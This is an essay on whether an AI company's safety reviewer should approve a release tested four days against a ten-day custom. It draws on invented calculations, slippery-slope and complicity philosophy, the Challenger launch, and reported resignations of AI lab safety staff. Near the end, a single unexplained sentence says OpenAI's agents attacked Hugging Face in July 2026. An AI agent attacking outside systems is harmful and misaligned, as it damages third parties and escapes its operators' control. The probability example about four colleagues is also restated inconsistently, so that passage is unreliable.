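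Weakening a safety norm does harm through the decisions people make. Colleagues' expectations may weaken too gradually to notice, but a manager eventually schedules either four days of testing or ten, and a tester either asks for more time or doesn't. Exceptions to the norm do this kind of harm only if they change some of these decisions, so it makes sense to estimate how much one more exception adds to the chance of a bad one. Nefsky's objection is therefore less troubling here than it is for pain, although nobody can measure that chance precisely.

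### The reviewer's decision in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the ten-day norm will collapse at some exception between the first and the twentieth, each equally likely, and that the collapse will cost 1,000 points. Approving the upgrade on day four brings a benefit of 10 points. The expected cost of the first exception is

1,000 × 1/20 = 50 points.

In the terms used earlier, *p* is 5 percent and *L* is 1,000. If her refusal would stop the release, the reviewer should refuse.

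Refusing is still better if an executive would overrule her nine times out of ten. Her refusal then works only one time in ten, so in expectation it saves 5 points and gives up 1 point of benefit, a net gain of 4. Comparing the 5 points saved with the full benefit of 10 would wrongly favor accepting, because the company still gets its 10 points whenever the executive overrules her.

Accepting becomes better only if refusing has a cost of its own. She may spend a week arguing, or managers may listen less to her next objection. If *q* is the chance that her refusal prevents the exception and *c* is the cost of refusing whether or not it works, she should refuse when

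*q* × (50 − 10) > *c*.

When *q* is 10 percent, refusing is worth it if she would lose less than 4 points by doing so. If she would lose 9, she should accept.

| Loss if the norm collapses | Chance that refusing works | Expected gain from refusing, before its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 100% | −5 |
| 100 | 10% | −0.5 |

A safety staff member should first compare the expected damage to the norm with the benefit of the release. If the damage is smaller, as it is when the loss is only 100, she should accept the release, however much power she has. If it is larger, the decision depends on how likely her refusal is to work and what she would lose by refusing.

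The number of exceptions the norm has already survived also matters. If it has survived ten and must still collapse by the twentieth, the eleventh has a 1 in 10 chance of ending it and an expected harm of 100. On these assumptions, each exception that passes without trouble makes the next one more dangerous, although colleagues will probably take it as a sign that exceptions are safe. They could be right if the norm might never collapse, because a long run of harmless exceptions is then some evidence that it won't. And if every exception has the same 5 percent chance of ending the norm, the expected harm stays at 50.

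If other reviewers will make at least twenty exceptions whatever she does, the norm will collapse anyway, and her approval can only bring the collapse forward. Chappell argues in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that when other people are certain to cause a harm regardless, there is no point in "delusional attempts to 'cooperate'" with them. He thinks moral theory should permit her to go along and that the fault lies with the others. This argument requires certainty that the others will act regardless of her. If some of them would be copying her, their exceptions are partly an effect of her approval and belong in the calculation. Copying is most likely after the first exception, which gives later reviewers a precedent.

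### Whether other people's later decisions count

Nearly all of the 1,000 points come from choices that other people will make. If a manager gives a major new model only four days of testing next year, the reviewer could say that the manager is to blame and that her approval of a harmless upgrade has nothing to do with it.

She may be right about the blame, but she can still ask what her approval makes more likely. Lawyers call this a slippery slope argument. Frederick Schauer's 1985 article "Slippery Slopes" distinguishes the tolerable "instant case" from the intolerable "danger case" it might lead to. Here the instant case is the upgrade tested for four days, and the danger case is a major model tested for only four days. Someone who thinks the upgrade itself is unsafe can object to it directly, but someone who grants that it is safe has to explain how approving it would lead to the danger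 case.

In court, precedent can be part of the explanation. Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, stresses that a precedent binds a later judge even if she thinks it was wrong. Twenty years earlier, he had pointed out that judges have to look forward as well as back, because their decisions will limit later judges.

A safety reviewer's approval doesn't bind anyone the way a legal precedent binds a court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, people don't normally think that deciding something once commits them to deciding it the same way again, unless someone has relied on the earlier decision or come to expect another like it. People in a company often have such expectations. A product manager who has planned a launch around four days of testing can complain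 that another team was allowed the same, and the next reviewer will find it awkward to refuse him.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Eugene Volokh (2003) examined how one decision can make another more likely, including by changing people's attitudes. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, he explains that people often assume an existing rule has a sound justification, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justification. The effect depends on what they think the justification is, so colleagues who hear only "four days" may conclude that four days is enough for anything.

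People also tolerate small changes. In *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, Volokh notes that legal rules are often vague at the edges, and that judges can extend them there a little at a time. The term "minor upgrade" is vague in the same way. If a 2 percent gain on a capability test counts as minor, a manager with a 3 percent gain will ask why his doesn't, and the same argument may then apply to 4 percent.

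A careful rule also takes work to apply. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of obscenity, which American free speech protections don't cover. The Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing that exception, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply. Similarly, a company that allows four days for minor upgrades needs someone to decide, before every release, whether the upgrade is minor. In a busy month it may settle on one number for everything. Ten days would be as simple to apply as four, but deadlines make four the more likely choice.

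### Confining an exception

One objection, which Rizzo and Whitman consider in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, is that the company can approve the harmless upgrade now and refuse the dangerous shortcut later. This objection works best when the same person makes both decisions, remembers the first, and is under no more pressure the second time, but the reviewer may have moved to another team by then.

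However, Rizzo and Whitman also point out that actions in law and policy usually need a justification, so a slippery slope involves arguments as well as actions. This suggests confining an exception by justifying it with reasons that don't carry over to the danger case. "A rival is releasing next week" would justify a short test for almost any model. "The capability tests found no meaningful gain, and experts spent ten days attacking its predecessor" would not justify one for a major new model, or even for the next upgrade, since experts would have spent only four days attacking that upgrade's predecessor.

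In the numerical example, the exception has an expected loss of 50 points and a benefit of 10. For approval to break even, writing down a narrow reason would therefore have to cut the chance of collapse from 5 percent to 1 percent. That may be realistic if later reviewers have to read the reason and can enforce it, but not if the reason stays in an old email.

Almost any decision could set a precedent for something worse, so a reviewer who refuses whenever she can imagine that happening will block many good releases. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh describes how people may vote against a good proposal they support because they fear what will follow, and everyone loses the benefit. He suggests that pairing the proposal with another sometimes helps. The reviewer could ask the company to approve the upgrade and adopt a written ten-day rule for major models on the same day.

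A refusal can also set a precedent. Managers who see safety staff hold up a harmless upgrade may start to argue that safety reviews are a formality that wastes time. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* quotes Schauer's warning that exaggerated slippery slope claims make it easy for experts "to sneer at all slippery slope arguments". The philosopher Hugh LaFollette complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that such arguments sway people even when the details are vague or missing. He thinks a sound one can usually be put in a better way. For the reviewer, that would mean naming who is likely to copy the exception, for which kind of model, and why.

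### Judging acts or judging rules

The calculations so far cover one approval at a time. A rule consequentialist instead holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Kagan notes that this view makes it easy to show that a polluter acts wrongly even if his own factory makes no difference, since a rule against polluting would have better results than a rule that permits it. The reviewer could likewise keep to ten days because it is the best general rule, without estimating the effect of making an exception herself. Kagan rejects the approach because whether an act is right would no longer depend on its own consequences.

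Asking "What if everyone did that?" raises a different problem, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The reviewer may not want everyone to cut tests from ten days to four, but she may be happy for everyone to do so when the upgrade is minor and the exception won't spread. Parfit observes that a person can rationally will that nobody contributes in cases where they know their own contribution would make no difference.

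In the 1950s, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for following a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. If approving the upgrade would still do more good after the reviewer has counted its risks, the effect on later releases and the chance that she is mistaken, then by refusing she would give up a real benefit to protect a rule whose only purpose was to produce good results.

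A defender of rules can answer that the best rule would already allow breaches that do more good. But following a rule that allows every such breach is no different from judging each act separately. The more useful answer is that a reviewer with four days left and a manager at her desk will sometimes think she has found a justified exception when she hasn't.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she receives 100 requests for a short test over several years. Counting effects on later decisions, granting 80 of them would do 10 points of good each, and granting the other 20 would do 100 points of harm each. If she always insists on ten days, she gains and loses nothing. If she judges each case and grants all 80 good requests, she gains 800 points but loses 100 for each bad request she also grants. She does better than the fixed rule only if she grants fewer than eight of the 20 bad requests.

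Smart's charge of rule worship is fair against a reviewer who would let through two and still refuses everything, but not against one who knows they would let through twelve. Most people can't easily tell which they are, since a bad approval may do no visible harm for years. The company can find out by finishing the skipped tests after each release. If one minor upgrade in 20 had a serious flaw that those tests would catch, 50 upgrades in a row would come back clean only about 8 percent of the time. After 50 clean results, insisting on ten days for minor upgrades would look a lot like rule worship, and the company would do better to change the rule for all of them than to have reviewers break it one upgrade at a time.

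## What the role of safety staff requires of them

Ordinary morality lets people impose small risks on strangers for the sake of those close to them. A parent may drive a child to school instead of using the bus, although one more car slightly raises the chance of a fatal accident. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, use this example to ask whether an engineer may weigh other people's safety in the same way at work. A safety reviewer is in a similar position. Nobody would expect a customer or shareholder to hold up an upgrade over six days of testing. But the company hired the reviewer to care about safety, and other people rely on her to do so, so she may owe them more than a customer would.

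### The night before the Challenger launch

Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the booster maker Morton Thiokol, was both an engineer and a manager. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and they feared that the O-rings would seal more slowly in the cold. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the site, told his colleagues to involve Lund. McDonald later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had wanted the decision to be an engineering decision and not a management one.

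That evening Lund told NASA by telephone that the engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall centre said he was "appalled" by the advice, but added that he would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under it.

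Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of the engineers tried again to persuade the managers. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, and Roger Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot that had got past the seals on the coldest flight. Both men stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalled in his account at the Online Ethics Center that Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Kilminster read NASA a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke.

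Lund later testified that he had not noticed that the roles had switched. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't prove it.

The exchange about hats became a standard lesson in putting safety before the schedule. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* draws on Diane Vaughan's research to argue that this reading is mistaken. The managers had some technical reasons. An O-ring had sealed in tests despite a cut of 125 thousandths of an inch, and Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had worked at 30°F, though in a test rig and not in a real joint. Mason was also an engineer and had reviewed the evidence himself. Lund may have sincerely come to believe the launch was an acceptable risk.

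Even so, his reversal deprived NASA of information it needed. Boisjoly accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide against him. Thiokol's managers could have recommended the launch while telling NASA that their engineers opposed it. Instead, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five in the morning that the issue had been resolved. When the Commission's chairman asked him about this, Lucas said he was certain he would have thought differently if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

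The reviewer with the four-day test can likewise let an executive overrule her without changing her recommendation, so that anyone who reads the file can see that they disagreed. If she rewrote it to suit him, the file would show only that safety staff approved.

### Why an engineer should keep to a code

The philosopher Michael Davis used Lund's case in a 1991 article, "Thinking Like an Engineer", to explain why anyone should obey a professional code. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* contains much the same argument.

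If engineers had no shared rule about public safety, an engineer whose employer asked her to approve something dangerous could object only as a private person. The employer could treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and replace her with an engineer who had none. If most engineers keep to a code that puts safety first, her replacement will probably object too, so the employer gains little by replacing her. Davis therefore sees a code as a contract between professionals that protects each of them from pressure to cut corners.

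How well the code protects her depends on how many of the others keep it. Suppose that after she refuses to sign, a manager can ask four other reviewers, who decide independently. If each of them would refuse half the time, the chance that at least one signs is

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94 percent.

Suppose a safety staff member refuses to approve a release, but it can still go ahead if any one of four colleagues approves it. If each colleague independently refuses 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least one approves is 34 percent. If each refuses 99 percent of the time, the chance falls to 4 percent. Her refusal is therefore much more likely to stop the release when her colleagues nearly always refuse than when they might go either way.

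Lund may never have promised to follow any code, and no law bound all engineers to one. Davis writes in *Ethics and Engineering* that the profession never accepts this as a defence, because a person takes on the code by claiming to be an engineer. In *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, Davis (2002) grounds the obligation in fairness. People who declare a profession get work partly because employers expect them to meet its standards. If they then fall short, they cheat the colleagues who meet those standards.

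On this view, Lund could have justified his reversal only by pointing to Thiokol's interests and his own. He could not have allowed other engineers the same excuse, since the code was meant to rule it out. Luegenbiehl and Davis conclude that he let down the engineers who had built up the practice of saying "no" and being heard.

They add the condition that engineers generally act as the code requires, whether or not they have read it. Otherwise the code is a "dead letter" and each engineer has to fall back on private judgement. They think the code met this condition at Thiokol, because Lund's engineers had put safety first without being told to.

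A code can also be bad. Under the American electrical engineers' code of 1912, members were to treat protecting a client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation, and they had few duties to the public beyond educating it. Lund could have quoted that code in his defence. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, complains that appraising engineering largely by engineers' own codes leads to conflicting results. Davis can answer that a code binds only if a reasonable engineer would want everyone to follow it. But then much of the obligation comes from what the code requires, and less from the fact that colleagues share it.

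### Staff without a profession of their own

AI safety staff have no licence and no binding code of their own. Most American engineers have no licence either, and engineering societies rarely punish anyone for breaking their codes. Davis defines a profession as people in one occupation who have organised voluntarily to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal, beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality require. This definition does not require a state licence, but it does require organisation, which safety staff mostly lack. They come from machine learning, computer security, biology and law, and they have no agreed standard by which one of them could say that no competent safety reviewer would sign a given report.

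Some safety staff may belong to professional bodies that have codes of ethics. The National Society of Professional Engineers revised its code in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in 2018, and its members agree to abide by it, according to Communications of the ACM.

Under either code, the reviewer would have to be honest about the four days. NSPE requires engineers to include all relevant information in their reports, and ACM asks computing professionals to fully disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate people. She would have to write that experts had not done most of the slow work of attacking the safeguards by hand.

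Neither code clearly requires her to refuse. Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose employer overrules her must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority, but only if the circumstances endanger life or property, and a modest upgrade probably doesn't. Under the ACM code, members must report signs of risk and may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders ignore those signs. But they should first assess the situation carefully, because capricious or misguided reports can do harm.

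NSPE's rules allow engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. If an employer insists that they approve others, engineers must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This applies even when breaking the standard would do no harm, so an engineer doesn't have to show that a plan is dangerous before refusing to sign it. If ten days of testing were an applicable standard, the reviewer could not approve the upgrade on day four, however safe it looked. But ten days is only an unwritten custom at one company, and a reviewer who treated it as a binding standard would be making up her own rule.

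ACM's code deals with AI more directly. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* quotes its requirement of "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes another provision, which says that a system needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use if nobody can reliably predict its future risks. That gives the reviewer a good argument for running the six missing days of tests after the release. ACM can also investigate a complaint against a member and take it to a full hearing. But an AI company doesn't have to hire ACM members, so the code can't protect the reviewer from a colleague who isn't one.

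So Davis's argument carries over only where safety staff uphold a standard together. They do at the reviewer's company, since her colleagues would ask her why she stopped at day four. She has benefited from that standard whenever a manager gave her ten days without an argument. She therefore owes it to her colleagues at least not to undercut them quietly.

A reviewer owes less loyalty to colleagues who keep the custom as the custom weakens. Once four colleagues have signed after short tests, the fifth has little left to be loyal to. Parfit's principle about harm that people do together, however, makes the case against the fifth reviewer stronger. The two arguments can both be right because they identify different wrongs. The first reviewer to accept four days is unfair to colleagues who are still holding out for ten, while the fifth knowingly adds to a harm that is already under way.

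Fairness also gives her less reason to hold out for the sake of staff at other companies. If reviewers at a rival have never insisted on ten days, she doesn't take advantage of them by accepting four. She would owe them more if both companies' staff had long refused to sign any report that hid which tests had been skipped.

### The case for going along

The company hired the reviewer to advise on releases, not to decide how long testing should last. If every reviewer enforced her own idea of the standard, whether an upgrade was released would depend on who was on duty that week. Unlike her, executives answer to a board for their decisions. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers.

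This gives her good reason to accept being overruled, but not to keep quiet. If she thinks the approval will make four days the custom, she should tell the executive so as part of advising him well. She could write that the upgrade is probably safe but that she recommends against treating the short test as a precedent. The executive may still disagree, but if he asks her to delete the warning because it isn't helpful, he is asking for something close to what Mason asked of Lund.

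The argument about advice also doesn't apply to all safety staff. Maintaining the standard is part of the job for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's advisory group, so they have less excuse than a tester for judging each release separately.

Another reason to accept such releases is that a reviewer who objects to everything loses influence. Suppose she objects to 20 releases and two of them turn out to have serious flaws. A manager who knows only that she has objected again should put the chance of a serious flaw at about 10 percent. If she had objected to only four releases, including the same two, the chance would be about 50 percent, and he would have a much better reason to listen to her.

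But influence is only worth saving if she eventually uses it. When a standard weakens gradually, no single step may ever seem important enough to object to, and she could leave the company years later without having used her influence to protect the standard. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what she is saving it for, such as the first major model that the company schedules for fewer than ten days, and telling a colleague. She can also object less forcefully, since a paragraph in a report about the missing tests tries a manager's patience less than an attempt to block the launch.

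The hardest argument to answer is that someone less careful would sign in her place. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George is a chemist who badly needs work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much overall good they do, would tell George to take the job because his family would have an income and the weapons would advance more slowly.

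Williams objected that this answer treats George as a mere channel between other people's plans and the best available result. George has built his life around certain convictions. Williams argued that if George has to give them up whenever somebody else's behaviour makes that useful, he loses his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between a person's actions and deepest commitments.

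The reviewer's situation is milder than George's, because she presumably believes in most of what her company does and objects to one testing schedule. If she treated every argument about schedules as a matter of integrity, nobody could run a team with her in it. Williams's objection would apply more strongly if she had taken the job to stop companies from releasing models on thin evidence and was now signing off on such releases.

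The replacement argument can explain why a careful person should keep the job only if she does it differently from the person who would replace her. If she signs everything her replacement would have signed, her staying changes none of those decisions. She should be able to say what she does differently. She may, for example, design better tests or report problems that a less careful person would have missed, in which case one signature on a harmless upgrade matters less.

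The argument can also be self-fulfilling. Five reviewers might each sign because they expect one of the others to sign anyway, although all five would have refused if they had trusted each other to refuse. Davis thinks a code is meant for this situation.

### Complicity and lending credibility

She may be complicit even if her signature makes no difference to what happens. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part changed the outcome. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Each airman took part in destroying the city, though there were so many of them that the absence of any one would hardly have mattered.

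Under Kutz's principle, the reviewer could not excuse herself by saying that someone else would have signed, but the principle applies only if she intends to take part in something wrong. She intends to help release a harmless upgrade, which isn't wrong, and only foresees that the testing standard may suffer. The principle fits better a year later, if staff know that the company is cutting tests of major models to four days and sign their reports as their part in making those cuts.

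In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how central a person's contribution was, how much she knew, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They think accepting some complicity can be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid workers served refugee camps where many of the killers had taken control. Some of their aid would strengthen the killers, but if they left, they would abandon people who needed food and medicine.

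By these measures, the reviewer is only slightly complicit in weakening the standard if she openly opposes the shorter test and the company could release without her signature. She is more complicit if the procedure requires her signature and she keeps her doubts to herself. Even slight complicity is not in itself a reason to sign. Aid workers who stayed in the camps could point to patients who would otherwise have died. The reviewer also needs to identify some benefit of signing, even if it is only that customers get a useful upgrade six days sooner.

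A respected reviewer's reputation makes executives listen when she objects, but it also makes her exceptions spread further. If she accepts four days, a manager can tell the next reviewer that even she thought it was enough. Nobody would be impressed to hear that about a colleague who signs everything. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Lucas felt reassured partly because he had heard that NASA's "most knowledgeable people" agreed with Thiokol.

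A careful person's signature has different effects from a careless person's, so it isn't quite right that she should sign because a careless person would otherwise sign instead. She can limit how much others can rely on her reputation by stating that she is approving only this upgrade, after these tests, which did not include a full attempt to break the safeguards by hand. Someone may still leave those words out of the summary that reaches the executive, so she should ask to see the summary.

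### When nobody seems answerable

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

The Challenger launch is a clear example. Hardy relied on the contractor, Thiokol, and would not launch against its advice, but Thiokol's managers changed that advice after hearing what he and Mulloy thought of it. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that he himself decided not to take the matter to the next level up. Later that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at that level, about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-ring argument, which he considered settled. Lucas didn't mention it to Aldrich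 either, because Aldrich was not in his reporting channel.

The drift to four-day tests at the reviewer's company would have the same structure. The testers, the reviewer, the product manager and the executive who follows the safety staff's recommendation could each do an acceptable job, and none of them would have chosen four days as the standard for major models.

Thompson proposed asking what each individual did, what they knew or should have known, and what else they could have done. He rejected putting all the blame on whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing, and he rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets each of its members off. Under his test, the reviewer is answerable for keeping quiet if she expected the exception to spread and had reason to think that no one else was watching for it, but she is not responsible for everything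 that followed her approval. The product manager, who saw only a number of days in a calendar, is less answerable than she is.

In later work, Thompson put more weight on making particular people responsible in advance for how an organisation's procedures work. The reviewer's company could do this by naming one person to account for testing times across all releases. Until it does, every reviewer can reasonably think the trend is someone else's responsibility.

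### Which duty comes first

Professional codes deal fairly well with conflicts between an employer and the public. The code that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted in 1979 limited engineers' obligations to an employer to those consistent with the rest of the code, so the public came before the employer. That doesn't settle the reviewer's problem, because the public has interests on both sides. Some people would benefit from having the upgrade now, and others might suffer later from a model that nobody had tested properly.

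The reviewer can resolve this by putting the single decision first. She recommends the release on day four, lists the tests she didn't run, and leaves testing policy to whoever sets it. She stays within what she knows, and customers for one product don't have to wait because of a dispute about others. But when, after several such approvals, the company schedules four days for a major new model, she will object, because skipping the tests is now a bad decision even when judged alone. By then the manager can point to five precedents, and the experts who do the slow manual work may have moved to other projects, so she will have to argue for six days of testing that nobody used to question.

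She could instead put the shared standard first and decline to recommend the release until day ten. Managers would learn not to ask for exceptions, and she would not have to estimate how far each one might spread. But this is a bad choice when the upgrade repairs a security hole that criminals are already using. Waiting six more days for tests meant to protect customers would leave them exposed. She could allow exceptions for emergencies, but someone would have to decide each time what counts as one, with a deadline approaching and a manager who thinks his launch qualifies. Putting the standard first is also a bad choice if ten days was never a sensible wait for minor upgrades.

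Or she could agree to the release and accept a duty to press for reform. She would recommend the upgrade because it is probably safe, then ask the people who set policy to decide how long such tests should last, and keep asking until they do. Customers would get the upgrade, and the people with authority over testing would have to address the standard openly. How hard she is obliged to press depends on her position. The head of a safety department can raise the question with the chief executive, while a new tester may only be able to raise it with her manager.

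If the reviewer signs off on a release and presses for reform separately, the reform can keep being put off because, unlike the release, it usually has no deadline. Thiokol's engineers wrote increasingly alarmed memos during 1985 while the shuttle kept flying. If she signs off on five short tests and nobody answers her five memos about testing policy, the custom of testing for four days will be about as strong as if she had never written. At some point, her duty to press for reform has to affect what she signs. She could tell her manager that she will recommend this upgrade after four days of testing, but not another one until someone has decided what the rule is.

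## What staff can do when they disagree, and what followed when they did

A reviewer who tells her manager that this is the last four-day test she will recommend is still cooperating, but she has set a limit. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving straight away.

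Someone who is loyal in this sense, attached to a company rather than obedient to it, has more reason to argue with it, and her managers have more reason to listen if they know she could leave. But Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so a declining organisation loses its best critics. Those who stay can also deceive themselves. The worse the organisation behaves, the more they think it needs a decent person inside, so they never resign. The temptation to stay is strongest when the organisation can harm everybody, because quitting gives no protection from what it does next.

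### Seven responses to one release

The reviewer with the four-day test has at least seven options, and she can combine some of them.

| Response | This release | The norm | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Goes ahead | Weaker, because safety staff seem content with four days | Little, unless something goes wrong |
| Sign with recorded dissent | Goes ahead | Later reviewers can see that she objected, and why | Some irritation |
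| Sign on condition that a rule changes | Goes ahead if the company agrees | Possibly stronger than before, if the company keeps its word | Some of her influence |
| Escalate | A senior person decides, perhaps after a delay | Depends on the answer, which becomes a precedent | A strained relationship with her manager |
| Refuse | Often goes ahead over her objection | Managers learn that a short test costs them an argument | Influence, and perhaps her place on later reviews |
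| Resign | Usually goes ahead | Loses a defender, but may get attention | Her salary, unvested shares and say in later releases |
| Speak publicly | Rarely changes in time | Outsiders can hold the company to it | Possible dismissal, legal trouble and fewer job offers |

A recorded dissent is a written objection that stays on file and must be answered, whether or not the release goes ahead. Recording one is easy, but it can become a ritual. Hirschman described how officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War became the government's accepted sceptics. They felt better for having spoken, and their colleagues discounted their objections in advance because they knew what they would be. A reviewer who attaches the same paragraph to every release may end up in the same position.

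Signing on condition that a rule changes, or conditional assent, lets her trade something the company wants now for something the norm needs later. In the earlier numerical example, the upgrade was worth 10 points, the exception carried an expected loss of 50, and a refusal that worked one time in ten gained 4 points. Suppose she instead offers to sign if the company adopts a written ten-day rule for major models, and the release goes ahead even if the company says no. If the company has a 40 percent chance of agreeing and a 50 percent chance of then keeping the rule, and if keeping it removes the whole expected loss, her offer gains

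0.4 × 0.5 × 50 = 10 points.

The offer works better than refusing partly because customers get the upgrade either way, so managers have less reason to fight her. The offer is weaker if managers know she would sign anyway. She needs the rule in force before the release, or at least a date and a named person responsible for it, because afterwards she has nothing left to withhold.

Escalation can backfire. If the chief executive hears the whole argument and approves four days of testing, that sets a stronger precedent than a product manager's hurried approval. But someone with authority over testing then has to defend the decision.

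### OpenAI's departures and exit terms in 2024

Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-led the company's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team when he left, and its board set up a safety committee later that month. His criticism may have been one reason for the committee, but Sutskever had left in the same week, and the company was facing several controversies.

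OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI's chief executive apologised and the company released former employees from the promise. OpenAI later wrote that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

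This is probably the clearest public case of an objection that changed a rule. The company dropped a specific demand within days of the publicity, and the publicity is enough to explain why. But Kokotajlo's refusal had little visible effect until a journalist reported the terms, and the rule governed what former staff could say, not how OpenAI tested its models.

In June, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, joined eleven other current and former AI company employees in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such promises, create an anonymous channel for concerns, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. In September, Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about artificial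 general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human work. A California law later required an anonymous channel, though it is unclear how much the letter contributed to it.

Kokotajlo's account of why he left OpenAI fits Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics. He told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He was already worried about the changing culture before three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats in November 2023, but he said their removal "sort of sealed the deal". Others left after him. Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI readiness team he had advised, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, left late that year. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his warning that the race towards AGI was "a very risky gamble".

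Adler continued to influence OpenAI's standards after he left. A year later, he was one of the two critics who publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An employee who raised the same objection internally might have had better information but would have reached far fewer people.

Gizmodo listed further departures up to July 2026, when OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, and its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, both left. OpenAI had disbanded Achiam's Mission Alignment team that February. These departures show that the company kept losing experienced safety leaders, but they don't show that each one left in protest. People also change jobs for money, family or a better project, and technology companies often reorganize their teams.

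### Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Because he named no release or rule, his letter gave Anthropic nothing definite to answer or correct. About two weeks later, the company ended its general pledge to pause. The resignation did not stop that change, which Karnofsky had worked towards for about a year, and Sharma did not publicly give it as his reason for leaving.

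Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned that same week over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first ads to follow the principles OpenAI had announced, but feared that later ones would not, because the income would give the company a growing reason to override its own rules.

Her argument has the same structure as the reviewer's worry about the four-day test. OpenAI had already started testing the advertisements when she left, so her resignation could affect only later steps. If the company keeps to its principles, it will be hard to tell whether her warning helped or her prediction was wrong.

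Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. This visible financial sacrifice made it difficult to dismiss him as someone who objected only after getting rich. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls Coxon the most famous of the employees who quit in protest and credits him with a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their doubts private speak up because others have.

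Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to control its pace. He had already signed a letter on the subject in July, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so Coxon may have affected the timing of executives' statements more than their beliefs.

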